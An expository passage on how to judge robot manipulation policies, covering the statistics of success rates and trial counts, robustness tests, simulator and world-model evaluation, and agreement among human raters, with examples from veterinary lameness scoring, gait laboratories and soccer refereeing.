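Marking the points where a robot's fingers touch an object might help a judge in a similar way, but the evidence for this is indirect. The marks would also have to be accurate. If software marked contact on an object that a finger had only passed in front of, the judge might be more likely to believe the robot had grasped it.

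A computed summary replaces the movement with a number. In *Visual vs objective lameness assessment*, Pfau, Sepulveda Caviedes and colleagues compared such numbers with experts' scores of racehorse videos. A single measure of how unevenly the pelvis moved agreed with the experts on 90% of the horses they considered lame in a hind leg and 93% of those they did not. The corresponding measure for the head identified only 69% of the horses they considered lame in a front leg. Because the experts' scores were the standard, the comparison can't show whether the numbers were more accurate than the experts.

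Training can make people better at judging what they see, sometimes quickly. After less than two hours of the game, the students were about as accurate as experts who had scored the same animations. Their balanced accuracy at telling lame horses from sound ones was about 0.86 for the front legs but 0.62 for the hind legs. They correctly called 85% of the horses with a lame hind leg lame, but they also called 61% of the sound horses lame. They had become better at detecting unevenness than at recognizing when there was none. More practice with sound horses might correct this without any change to the display.

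A checklist could direct attention to the right evidence, but a long one might distract from it. Starke and May (2017), in *Veterinary student competence in equine lameness recognition and assessment*, found that inexperienced students named many more signs of lameness than experienced ones did. The inexperienced students watched the legs, while the experienced ones mainly watched the head and the base of the spine, where the best evidence is. A useful checklist for this task might list only those two places. It would need testing before anyone relied on it, because the film by Leclercq and colleagues also showed people where to look and had no measurable benefit.

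It may be better to hide information that misleads people in a known way. Chiba and colleagues mention research showing that orchestras hired significantly more women after they began holding auditions behind a screen. The screen hid nothing that listeners needed to judge the sound. The rule limiting slow motion in soccer has a similar purpose, since a referee is better off not watching a tackle at quarter speed when deciding how violent it was. A person judging a robot that hands over a knife could use slow motion to check when the gripper let go, and normal speed to judge whether the movement was abrupt.

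A judge still has to decide how much a piece of evidence should count, however it is displayed. Leclercq and colleagues cite a study of 222 horses whose owners considered them sound, in which more than 70% moved unevenly enough to exceed the sensor thresholds. Some may have been in pain that their owners missed, and others may simply have moved that way. A vet who sees the exact measurement no longer has to detect the unevenness, but still has to work out whether the horse is in pain.

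## Why can one recorded episode not show that a robot is reliable?

In the earlier dishwasher example, the recording showed that the arm had put one mug on the shelf unbroken. Whether the owner can leave the arm alone with the rest of the dishes depends on its reliability and robustness. Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed under stated conditions, such as this kitchen, these mugs and this lighting. Robustness is how well the robot keeps succeeding when conditions change, for example when someone moves the rack or buys heavier mugs. Both depend on episodes that the recording doesn't contain, so even perfect sensing of one episode leaves some error in judging them.

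Differences in reliability matter most when a robot repeats a task. If each dish is an independent attempt, an arm that handles 95% of dishes safely has a 36% chance of emptying a rack of 20 without a mistake. An arm that handles 99% safely has an 82% chance.

A success rate also means little unless we know how success was defined and whether the robot could retry. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 methods for controlling robot hands with several fingers. In one, a grasp counts as successful if the hand holds the object 10 centimeters above the table for 20 seconds, while in another, half a second in simulation is enough. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that a 90% success rate with retries is not the same as a 90% success rate on the first attempt.

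### One success, two possible policies

Suppose a robot's policy is equally likely to be one that succeeds 95% of the time or one that succeeds 60% of the time. An ideal judge watches one episode, sees it succeed, and has to say which policy it is. The chance that it is the better one is

$$P(95\% \mid \text{success}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.60} \approx 0.61$$

After a failure, the same calculation gives 0.11. The judge therefore does best by answering "95%" after a success and "60%" after a failure. That answer is wrong when the worse policy succeeds, which happens in 30% of cases, or when the better one fails, which happens in 2.5%. The total error is 32.5%, compared with 50% for a judge who guesses without watching an episode.

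If the outcome is all that the episode reveals about the policy, more cameras and sensors can't lower this figure. More episodes can.

| Episodes watched | Ideal judge's error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 32.5% |
| 5 | 15.2% |
| 10 | 6.6% |
| 20 | 1.6% |

### What a near miss reveals

An episode sometimes shows more than whether the robot succeeded. In the earlier example of a 300-gram mug, each finger had to press with at least 2.9 newtons to hold it. If a force trace shows that each finger pressed with 3 newtons, the same grip would have dropped any mug heavier than about 306 grams, including the same mug with two teaspoons of water left in it. This thin margin is some evidence that the robot isn't robust.

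The trace shows how firmly the robot gripped the mug this time, but not how its policy sets the grip force. A different policy might have squeezed harder on a heavier mug. The judge also needs to know the friction between finger and mug.

A near miss can also help identify an unreliable policy. Suppose the grip nearly slips in 10% of the better policy's successes and in half of the worse one's. A judge with the force trace should then answer "95%" only after a success with a firm grip. The judge will be wrong in the 30% of the worse policy's episodes that are firm successes and in the 14.5% of the better policy's episodes that are near misses or failures. The judge's overall error rate is the average of the two, about 22%.

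In this version of the example, a video that does not show near misses has a channel loss of about 10 percentage points, and the other 22 points are remaining error. The calculation also assumes that the judge knows how often each policy comes close to dropping something, which someone would have to learn from many other episodes.

### How many successes are enough?

In practice, nobody knows in advance that a policy has one of two success rates. Engineers instead calculate a lower bound, the lowest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the results. If a policy succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $p^n$. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so the lower bound $p_L$ satisfies

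$$p_L^{\,n} = 0.025, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p_L = 0.025^{1/n}$$

One success in one trial gives a lower bound of 2.5% on the robot's success rate, which rules out almost nothing. Twenty successes in 20 trials raise the bound to 83.2%, so a robot that fails one time in six could still have a perfect record over 20 trials.

Showing that a robot is at least 99% reliable takes far more. Here only the lower bound matters, so the whole 5% chance of error can go on that side. The number of trials without a failure must satisfy

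$$0.99^n \le 0.05$$

The smallest whole number that works is 299. A test that allows for one failure takes 473 trials.

When there are both successes and failures, a common choice is the Wilson interval. For an observed success rate $\hat p$ in $n$ trials, its ends are

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists the result for every possible score out of 10. Five successes give a range from 24% to 76%, eight give 49% to 94%, and ten give 72% to 100%. The Wilson interval is an approximation, and it is a poor one for very small samples. For one success in one trial it puts the lower bound at about 21% instead of 2.5%.

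Abuelsamen calculates that estimating a rate near 50%, where uncertainty is greatest, takes 93 trials for an interval of plus or minus 10 percentage points and 381 trials for plus or minus 5.

All of these counts hold only if the verdicts are correct. If a judge misses half of all failures, a robot that succeeds 98% of the time will appear to succeed 99% of the time. Running more trials with the same judge makes this estimate more precise but does not correct the error.

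### Trials that resemble one another

The counts also assume that one trial's outcome gives no information about the next. In a real laboratory, a slightly misplaced camera or an unusually slippery batch of mugs can affect every attempt in an afternoon. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent trials the results are worth:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

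Here $m$ is the number of trials in each session and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes in the same session. If 100 trials are split into five sessions of 20 and $\rho$ is 0.2, they provide only about as much information as 21 independent trials.

Dependence is even stronger when nobody resets the workspace between jobs. In the simulated factory tasks of *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), each job starts from whatever state the previous one left, so a misplaced part can spoil several later jobs. The paper recommends treating a whole run as one observation, or at least accounting for the dependence between its jobs.

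The same applies to claims about new objects. Testing 20 unfamiliar objects five times each produces 100 trials but only 20 objects. Abuelsamen estimates that this leaves an uncertainty of about 20 percentage points either way, and that reducing it to 10 takes about 93 objects. More trials with the same 20 objects can't show how the robot would handle an object of a different shape.

### Comparing two policies

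Developers often want to know which of two policies is better, which can take more trials than estimating one success rate. Gao and colleagues estimate that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy. This assumes the usual standards of a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

Larger differences are easier to detect. Distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 70% one takes 93 independent trials per policy. Starting both policies from the same positions can reduce this number because it removes some of the chance variation between them. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 matched pairs are enough if the policies get different outcomes from 30% of the starting positions. If they get different outcomes from 50%, matching does not reduce the number of trials needed.

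Most published tests are much smaller. Of the 113 methods in Abuelsamen's survey, 89 were tested on a real robot. For 19 of those, the number of trials was not reported. For another 39, it was reported per task or condition, where the most common number was 10 and the median was 15.

Abuelsamen notes that even 20 trials per policy are too few to reliably distinguish two policies whose success rates differ by 20 percentage points. Two equally good policies could easily score 14 and 10 out of 20 by chance.

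Some recent evaluations are larger. According to Abuelsamen, a Toyota Research Institute team ran 50 real trials and 200 simulated ones for each combination of policy, task and condition. The people running its trials did not know which policy they were testing. AutoEval, a system that resets the scene and scores the outcome automatically, ran about 850 episodes in 24 hours with three human interventions. At that pace, 299 trials would take less than nine hours, although errors in the automatic scoring could still bias the result.

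For RoboArena, seven institutions ran more than 600 real episodes and compared policies in pairs without knowing which was which. A buyer can't use the resulting ranking to predict how often a policy will succeed at a particular task, as Gao and colleagues point out, and even the top-ranked policy may fail half the time.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

Running a fixed number of trials can waste time when one policy is clearly better. But an engineer who runs an ordinary statistical test after every trial and stops at the first significant result will too often find a difference that isn't real, because each test is another opportunity for chance alone to produce a significant result.

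Sequential tests allow for this repeated checking. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe one called N-SCORE, which keeps a running measure of the evidence that a new policy is better than an old one. The measure starts at 1. After each pair of trials, it changes as follows:

$$X_n = X_{n-1}\,\big[1 + \xi_n\,(r_{1,n} - r_{0,n})\big]$$

The new and old policies receive scores $r_1$ and $r_0$, from 0 for no progress to 1 for complete success. The factor $\xi$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly a pair counts. It may depend on earlier results, but not on those of the current pair.

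Suppose $\xi$ is always 0.5. Each pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies the evidence by 1.5, and each pair in which only the old policy succeeds halves it. Pairs with equal scores leave it unchanged. For a 5% risk of error, the evaluator stops and declares the new policy better when the evidence reaches 20, which would happen after eight wins without a loss.

If the new policy is no better, the evidence does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the evidence ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks. If the trials run out before the evidence reaches 20, the result is inconclusive and does not show that the policies are equal.

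Snyder and colleagues applied several sequential tests to results from the Toyota team's study. The team had run each of two policies 50 times on each of five real-robot tasks, for 500 trials in all. STEP, the best test for success-or-failure scores, needed 376 trials and found a difference on two tasks. With partial credit for completed steps, N-SCORE needed 286 trials and found a difference on four. WSR, an older method, needed only 260 with partial credit. Much of the reduction in trials therefore came from the more detailed scores.

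However, partial credit measures progress, and a policy can make more progress on average without finishing the task more often. In *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), a policy earned 44% of the available credit on complex tasks but completed only 13.5% of them. The completion rate is the relevant figure for someone who needs the whole task done, such as emptying a dishwasher.

N-SCORE also depends on the trials being independent. If a loose camera gives the new policy an advantage all afternoon, the evidence can quickly reach 20 even though that advantage will be gone the next day.

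### High scores that depend on the scene

A policy can be reliable under the test conditions but fail when they change slightly. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *LIBERO-Plus*. They tested ten policies on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks, and changed one aspect of the scene at a time, such as the camera's position or the arm's starting pose. The table shows success rates for four of the policies.

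| Policy | Original scene | Camera moved | New starting pose | New lighting | New background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 43.7% | 68.2% | 92.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, with wrist camera | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 85.8% | 92.4% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 73.0% | 67.7% |

The original scores predicted robustness poorly. π0-FAST had the lowest original score of these four but did best when the camera moved. The wrist camera helped OpenVLA-OFT when the outside camera moved, probably because the wrist camera's view of the gripper stayed much the same, but it did not help when the starting pose changed.

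Fei and colleagues also changed the instructions. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without an instruction as with one. When the instruction changed from picking up alphabet soup to picking up tomato sauce, policies still tended to go for the original object, and success fell almost to zero.

A recording of the original task can't reveal this weakness, because a policy that understands "pick up the alphabet soup" and one that always reaches for the soup can produce the same episode. Telling them apart requires another episode with a different request. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) likewise attributes most scores above 90% on the original tasks to patterns memorized in training. Gao and colleagues report that its changes to objects, positions, instructions and surroundings reduced such scores to zero.

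Newer policies lose less performance when tasks are altered. *NF-VLA* (2026) lists a success rate of 96.85% on the unaltered LIBERO tasks for π0.5, a later policy in the same family as π0. On 10,030 altered versions of the tasks, π0.5 had a success rate of about 84% and a new method about 86%, based on counts in *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026).

Those counts also show how a paired comparison works. Both policies succeeded in 7,986 episodes and both failed in 899, so those episodes don't help determine which policy is better. The new method alone succeeded in 661, and π0.5 alone in 484. The difference, about 1.8 percentage points, is small but very unlikely to be due to chance.

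An average over many kinds of change can hide a weakness. The policy in *APT* (2026) succeeded 93.6% of the time under new lighting but only 63.1% of the time from new starting poses. The lower rate should matter to a buyer who plans to move the robot between benches, though it might not if the robot will always start from the same pose.

These tests use simulated scenes close to those the policies trained on. Yang and colleagues instead tested policies trained on real robot data in an unfamiliar simulator. On two easy tasks that involved putting a banana in a bowl, π0.5 succeeded 95% of the time when the objects were moved by up to 20 centimeters and 62.5% when they were moved by up to 30. It succeeded 85% of the time when the outside camera was moved and 60% when the wrist camera was moved. There were few episodes, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

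Testing robustness takes many trials because each new condition needs its own set. Abuelsamen calculates that 40 trials per condition are enough to rank roughly which changes do the most harm, but that confirming a drop in success rate from 50% to 30% takes about 101 per condition.

### New episodes from a simulator

Simulators make such numbers practical because a new episode only requires restarting the simulation, perhaps with the mug in a new place, and letting the policy act. Yang and colleagues ran each policy ten times on each of 120 tasks. They warn that when the success rate on a single task is near 50%, ten trials can only estimate it to within about 30 percentage points either way, although the average over all the tasks is much more precise.

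Simulated episodes may not resemble real ones. Abuelsamen cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 attempts in simulation and 47 of 50 at the same task on a real arm. A million more simulated attempts would have made the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the real success rate.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct this bias with a small number of real trials. Their method works as follows:

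1. Choose a large set of test situations at random from those the robot should handle.
2. Recreate each situation in the simulator and score the policy there.
3. Pick some of the situations at random and score the policy on the real robot too.
4. Add the average difference between the real and simulated scores in those pairs to the overall average from the simulator.

In symbols, with $n$ paired trials, $N$ additional simulated ones, real scores $Y_i$ and simulated scores $f_i$, the estimate is

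$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)$$

If the simulator's average is 0.80 and the real scores are 0.10 lower on average in the pairs, the corrected estimate is 0.70.

A simulator can therefore be badly biased and still useful. If it always scored the policy 0.10 too high, a few pairs would reveal the error, and the remaining tests could be run in simulation and corrected by that amount. A simulator that is right on average but wrong about which situations are hard for the policy is much less useful, because the differences then vary widely from pair to pair.

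With plenty of simulated trials, nearly all the uncertainty comes from those differences. The method beats real trials alone only if the differences vary less than the real scores do:

$$\text{Var}(Y - f) < \text{Var}(Y)$$

Expanding the left side shows how closely the scores must agree. If $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated scores and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each, the condition becomes

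$$\rho > \frac{\sigma_f}{2\sigma_Y}$$

When the two sets of scores are equally spread out, the correlation has to exceed 0.5.

Badithela and colleagues tried this on a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate, testing it with about 120 other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Scores gave partial credit, and the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. With 60 paired objects and 700 more in simulation, the interval for the average score narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. The method saved more than 25% of the real trials needed to reach the same precision without simulation.

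For a version of π0 trained to put seven kinds of object in a box, the correlation was 0.59 over four starting positions, and the simulator gave a saving of just over 20%. When the team left out the hardest position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulator saved nothing. The policy did well from the other three positions, and the simulator could not have predicted the small differences that remained, even with more simulated trials.

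The method's guarantee also depends on the real and simulated situations coming from the same population. The team didn't have thousands of real objects with matching digital models, so it took extra models from an existing library and removed those unlike the real objects. The corrected estimate could be wrong if the remaining models were still easier or harder to grasp than the real objects.

A simulator that ranks policies correctly may still not reduce the number of real trials needed. That requires predicting which situations a single policy will handle well, and a ranking only compares the policies' average performance. Yang and colleagues found that their simulator ranked four policies in the same order as RoboArena's real tests, which is encouraging, though the orders would match by chance one time in 24.

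### Episodes from a learned world model

A world model is an AI model that predicts what will happen after a robot's actions, often as video. It learns from recordings, so nobody has to build each scene and its physics by hand. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used one to estimate the success rates of six policies from RoboArena. For each of 90 sessions per policy, the model generated a video from the first image and the robot's recorded actions. GPT-5 then judged whether the robot in the video had succeeded. The estimated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983 across the six policies.

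This is a strong result for so few policies, but it does not show that the model can replace further trials, because the actions came from episodes that the real robots had already performed. To create a new episode, the policy would have to choose each action from the model's latest predicted image. A small error in one image could then lead to a different action, which would change the rest of the episode.

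Failures may be particularly hard for world models to predict, because most robot recordings show successes. Tu and colleagues found that existing models predicted failed episodes less accurately than successful ones. They trained their own model further on altered actions, such as closing the gripper too late, and rewarded it for generating videos that followed the actions and looked physically plausible. This improved its predictions for both successes and failures. A model without such training might show the gripper picking up a mug that a real gripper would have missed, making an unreliable robot look reliable.

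## Why do raters disagree after seeing everything?

Raters can learn how often a robot succeeds by watching more episodes, but not what counts as doing the job well. The two people who watched a robot hand a kitchen knife to a cook had the same facts but different standards for "careful". Well-informed raters can disagree for other reasons too, and the remedy depends on the reason.

### Four sources of disagreement

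Some disagreement comes from random variation in each rater's own scores. Someone who scores a handover 4 out of 5 in the morning may score the same recording 3 after lunch. This variation is part of the judge's shortfall, as are the vets' changed verdicts on repeated videos.

Raters can also have different thresholds. Two people may both think a slower handover is more careful, but one accepts anything below half a meter per second and the other accepts only speeds below a quarter of a meter per second. They would rank a set of handovers the same way but approve different numbers of them.

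Raters who weigh speed and smoothness differently can rank the same handovers differently. A busy cook may prefer a quick handover with a slight jerk to a slow, smooth one, while a nervous cook may prefer the slow one.

Finally, raters can interpret the task differently. One may think "hand me the knife" includes turning the handle toward the cook, while another thinks the robot has completed the task once the cook has the knife.

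Thresholds, weights and readings are lasting differences in the standard a rater applies. All three affect how people evaluate robots.

Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen (2026), in *Rollout then Recycle*, released 3,118 attempts by seven policies at the 12 tabletop tasks in ArmnetBench. An operator labeled each attempt a success, a failure or "suboptimal", meaning the robot reached the goal but with a poor-quality finish. Eight of the tasks had no "suboptimal" labels. On the other four, which included folding a tea towel and inserting a candle, 106 of the 302 attempts that reached the goal were labeled "suboptimal". This label affects the reward included in the dataset, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a suboptimal finish. Each label is one operator's judgment, so the data can't show whether another operator would have separated successes from suboptimal finishes in the same way.

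Weights can decide a comparison even when the measurements are not in dispute. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, timed four policies as a real robot arm moved objects such as batteries and towels between bins. Three ways of summarizing the times gave three different winners:

- GR00T N1.6 had the highest estimated share of placements finished within 30 seconds, at 51%.
- π0.5 did best on average time per placement relative to a human operator, although its lead over GR00T was too small to distinguish from chance.
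- ACT came third on average time but had the best chance of beating the human on a given placement, at about 13%.

ACT made more very quick placements, while the other two policies lost less time overall. Which policy is best depends on how much weight quick successes should get relative to long delays.

In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that people and the simulator's automatic check used different criteria for success. Engineers sorted 908 successful simulated attempts into high, medium and low quality. The check had passed another 79 attempts that people rejected, for instance because the object was already at its destination before the robot moved. The check required only that the object end up in the right place, but people also expected the robot to have put it there.

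### Kappa and the intraclass correlation

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance between two raters:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of episodes on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions.

Suppose Ana and Ben each label 100 handovers "careful" or "careless". They both answer "careful" on 45 and "careless" on 25, so their observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.70. Ana answers "careful" 70 times and Ben 50 times, so their expected agreement by chance is $0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.50$. Kappa is therefore $(0.70 - 0.50)/(1 - 0.50) = 0.40$.

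Ana approved and Ben did not in 25 of the 30 disagreements, and the reverse happened in only 5, an imbalance that kappa does not show. Random slips by two equally strict raters would split more evenly, so Ben probably has a higher threshold for approval.

For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation. The version that counts differences in strictness as disagreement is

$$\text{ICC}_1 = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{episodes}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{episodes}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

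The three variances measure how much scores differ because some episodes are better than others, because some raters are stricter than others, and for any other reason. Suppose Ana scores three handovers 3, 4 and 5, and Ben scores them 1, 2 and 3. The episodes' average scores are 2, 3 and 4, which have a variance of 1. The raters' averages are 4 and 2, which have a variance of 2. The third variance is 0 because Ben always scores two points lower than Ana. The intraclass correlation is therefore $1/(1+2)$, or about 0.33. An ordinary correlation would be 1, because a constant gap between raters doesn't affect it.

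When $k$ raters score every episode and researchers use the average, the last two variances shrink:

$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{episodes}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{episodes}} + (\sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}})/k}$$

A large enough panel produces a reliable average almost regardless of how much its members disagree. "Reliable" here means that another panel drawn from the same kind of people would produce similar averages.

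In the next example, ten invented raters score four handovers from 1 to 5. Five mainly value speed and five mainly value care.

| Handover | Each of five raters who value speed | Each of five raters who value care | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knife dropped | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fast but rough | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Slow but gentle | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Fast and gentle | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The intraclass correlation is about 0.67 for a single rater and 0.95 for the average of all ten. By the usual conventions, 0.95 is excellent. But the averages make the two middle handovers look equally good, though none of the ten raters thought they were. The correlation is high despite this disagreement because the dropped knife and the flawless handover received such different ratings.

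The intraclass correlation also can't separate lasting differences in taste from random slips, because it counts both as "rest". If the ten raters had reached the same scores through carelessness, the statistic would be identical. To separate them, a study would have to show each rater the same episode more than once.

### What people who rate robots agree on

People who rate robots agree most about whether the task succeeded. For *RoboLineage* (2026), a system that tracks robot training data, two experts independently reviewed 500 attempts at 25 tasks, using the raw video, the robot's logs, and a shared set of written rules. They agreed on the outcome in 97% of attempts, on whether to admit the attempt to a training set in 98%, and on the phase in which it first went wrong in 91%. They agreed on all three in 90% of attempts, for a kappa of 0.86.

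These percentages imply that the experts disagreed on something in 50 attempts, and on the phase in 45 of them. In at least 30 of the 45, they agreed on the outcome. A likely reason is that a failure can have more than one reasonable starting point. If a gripper picks up a cube off-center and the cube topples on release, one expert may blame the grasp and the other the release, although both saw the same events. Some of the 30 could also be oversights, which the published figures don't separate from differences in judgment.

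*RoboGaze* (2026) collected two independent annotations for each of 914 videos generated by robot world models. Annotators also agreed more on whether a video contained a failure (kappa of 0.74) than on how severe the failure was (0.58 on a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha). This comparison exaggerates the difficulty of judging severity, because a failure that only one annotator noticed also lowers the severity figure.

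Raters also agreed less on longer videos, with kappa for detecting failures falling from 0.77 on videos of up to 15 seconds to 0.63 on those longer than 80 seconds. People's standards are unlikely to change with the length of a video, so missed events explain the drop better than conflicting values do.

Judging quality is harder once every attempt has succeeded. In *Shades of Success*, Genua, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people to score 105 simulated attempts from 1 (failure) to 5 (perfect). The intraclass correlation for a single rater was 0.82 across all attempts but 0.58 across the 81 successes. Much of the agreement in the full set came from how easy it is to tell failure from success.

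The average of all 15 raters scored 0.99 on the full set and 0.95 on the successes. Genua and colleagues reasonably conclude that the average is a reliable reference for testing automatic scores. But the invented panel above also scored 0.95, even though half of its raters contradicted the other half. Without the individual ratings, we can't tell whether the real raters were divided in that way or merely inconsistent.

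The results suggest that people weigh qualities differently from task to task. Among successful peg insertions, jerkier attempts tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.55), apparently because raters cared most about how precisely the peg lined up with its hole. Among successful drawer closings, smoother attempts tended to get higher ratings (0.54). Both figures are rough because there were only 9 successful insertions and 14 successful drawer closings.

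In *BOT-Scale*, Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight people each score the same 800 videos of a simulated robot from 1 to 5. The intraclass correlation of the eight-person average, calculated for each of ten tasks and then averaged, was 0.951. The correlation for single raters was 0.821. They estimate that a ninth rater would have improved the reliability of the average by only 0.003, so eight were enough for a stable average.

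The gap between 0.951 and 0.821 comes mostly from averaging. Working backward from 0.951 with the formula above gives about 0.71 for a single rater, lower than the reported 0.821. Differences in strictness could explain this, because they lower an intraclass correlation but don't affect an ordinary correlation. Another possible explanation is that videos of the same task are harder to tell apart than videos of different tasks. Also, 37% of the videos showed failures, which makes agreement easier, as it did for Genua and colleagues.

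*Eval-Actions* (Liu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest agreement. Ten experts scored videos of real robots from 1 to 10, and the intraclass correlation was 0.88 for one expert and 0.99 for the average of ten. However, the researchers told the experts whether each attempt had succeeded, and success was one of the four scoring criteria, so some of the agreement was about a fact they had all been given.

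Raters still disagree when they only have to choose the better of two episodes. For *R2S-Eval* (2026), three annotators watched 200 pairs of videos from a simulated benchmark and chose the better attempt in each. They were unanimous on 78.5% of the pairs, while three people choosing at random would be unanimous on 25%. In 67 of the pairs, one robot had succeeded and the other had failed. If the annotators were unanimous on all 67, they were unanimous on only 68% of the other 133.

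This limits how well any judge can predict what one person will prefer. A judge that always gave the majority's answer would still disagree with a randomly chosen annotator on about 7% of the pairs. The same judge would make no errors if it were measured against the majority vote, but the results would then no longer show that the annotators disagreed.

### Agreement without accuracy

The two *RoboLineage* experts disagreed on 3% of outcomes, so their error rates must add up to at least 3%. The total could be much higher, because they could have made the same mistakes on outcomes where they agreed.

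When raters all watch footage from the same camera, none of them can see what it leaves out. Averaging their judgments reduces the errors that differ between raters but not the errors they share, so a panel of fifty watching the false grasp from 2017 could have been more confident than a panel of two without being more accurate.

Genua and colleagues found a shared blind spot of this kind. They recorded 360 demonstrations in which a person steered a real robot to stack cubes or put a can in a tray, and all 360 looked successful on visual inspection. A check of the objects' final positions then rejected 13. In five, the top cube was out of line with the bottom one, and in eight, the can stood off-center against the tray wall. The check used software that estimated positions from images, and these estimates can be off by millimeters, so a few of the 13 may have been acceptable. But having more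 people repeat the same visual inspection would not have been a good way to find the real failures.

A recording can also stop too soon. In one *RoboLineage* attempt, a stack of cubes looked stable in the last camera view and then slid out of position. The automated review accepted the attempt, and human raters who saw only that view would probably have agreed.

Raters may agree even about qualities that a camera captures poorly. The annotators in *R2S-Eval* judged control of force, among other criteria, from video alone. Their high rate of agreement doesn't show that they could see how hard the robot pressed. They may all have taken smooth movement as a sign of a gentle touch.

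### Gait laboratories and soccer

The best way to find disagreement that better recordings can't remove is to give people nearly all the physical facts and see whether they still disagree. Researchers in medicine and sport have done something close to this.

In a gait laboratory, cameras track markers on a patient's body while plates in the floor measure the force of each step. Specialists use the results to decide, for example, whether a child with cerebral palsy needs surgery. In 2000, the surgeon David Skaggs and colleagues gave several specialists the same gait data from the same patients. The specialists still disagreed about which problems the patients had and how to treat them.

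This rules out differences in what the specialists could see, but they could still have been missing information. The best operation depends on how the patient would walk afterward, which no recording made beforehand can show. Like a robot's reliability, that has to be estimated from other cases, and specialists at different hospitals have seen different cases. So they may have disagreed partly because none of them knew how the patient would walk, and only partly about how to weigh pain, risk and mobility.

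Soccer offers a cleaner contrast, since one match can include both kinds of question. A goal counts if the whole ball crosses the line. For decades, people argued about whether it had because they lacked a measurement. Goal-line technology now measures the ball's position and signals the referee, which usually ends the argument.

When video referees review a possible handball in soccer, they can replay the incident from several angles, and usually everyone can see that the ball struck the arm. The referee must then decide whether the arm made the player's body unnaturally bigger, given how the player was moving. Fans, players and former referees still argue about these decisions after watching every replay. A sensor in the ball could show whether it brushed a fingertip, but measuring the arm's angle would help only if the rules specified which angles are natural.

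Judging a robot's behavior can involve both a question of fact and a question of interpretation. With enough information, raters can settle whether the knife's blade came within 10 centimeters of the cook's hand, just as referees can settle whether a ball crossed the goal line. Raters may still disagree about whether the movement was careless, as referees do about handball after watching a replay.

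### Written criteria, separate scores or recorded disagreement

Written criteria are the most common remedy for disagreement. Valle and colleagues defined high, medium and low quality for each task. For picking up an object, high quality meant no hesitation and no drops, medium allowed one drop, and low covered repeated drops. Two engineers labeled the attempts, and a third settled their disagreements. The team reported a kappa of 85% for the first two engineers. They did not test the engineers without the definitions, so it is unknown whether the definitions improved agreement.

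Even careful definitions leave gaps. For the task of moving one object near another, the definition of medium quality allowed at most one drop, while the definition of low quality mentioned more than two. An attempt with exactly two drops fits neither definition.

Criteria can also rest on a debatable reading of the task. In the same task, the engineers gave low marks to some robots that changed the object's orientation, because an open bottle of water might spill. That rule is sensible for a bottle but arguable for an apple. When Valle and colleagues excluded those attempts, the correlation between the quality labels and a measure of how steadily the robot moved rose from 0.38 to 0.48 for the policy π0. Part of the measure's apparent weakness therefore came from the orientation rule, which it was never meant to capture.

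Narrower questions leave less room for interpretation. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) note in *Event2Reward* that when a cup slips from a gripper back onto the table, it is hard to say how much progress remains but clear that some has been lost. Their annotators therefore mark where progress stalls, reverses or recovers, without putting a number on it. The definitions also cover likely disputes. For example, a failed grasp counts as lost progress only if the robot was already holding the object. An AI model and independent human annotators chose the same main category for 87.56% of 8,146 attempts, though two people might agree more or less often than that.

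Asking raters for a separate verdict on each quality, as Torne and colleagues did, deals with disagreement caused by raters weighting the qualities differently. Xue and colleagues built an automatic scorer that similarly checks for seven kinds of fault, such as a clumsy grasp or a collision, and subtracts a penalty for each, so anyone can see why an attempt lost points. Two policies with nearly equal success rates, 94.2% and 94.3%, lost 2.87 and 4.33 points out of 100 for faults in their successful attempts.

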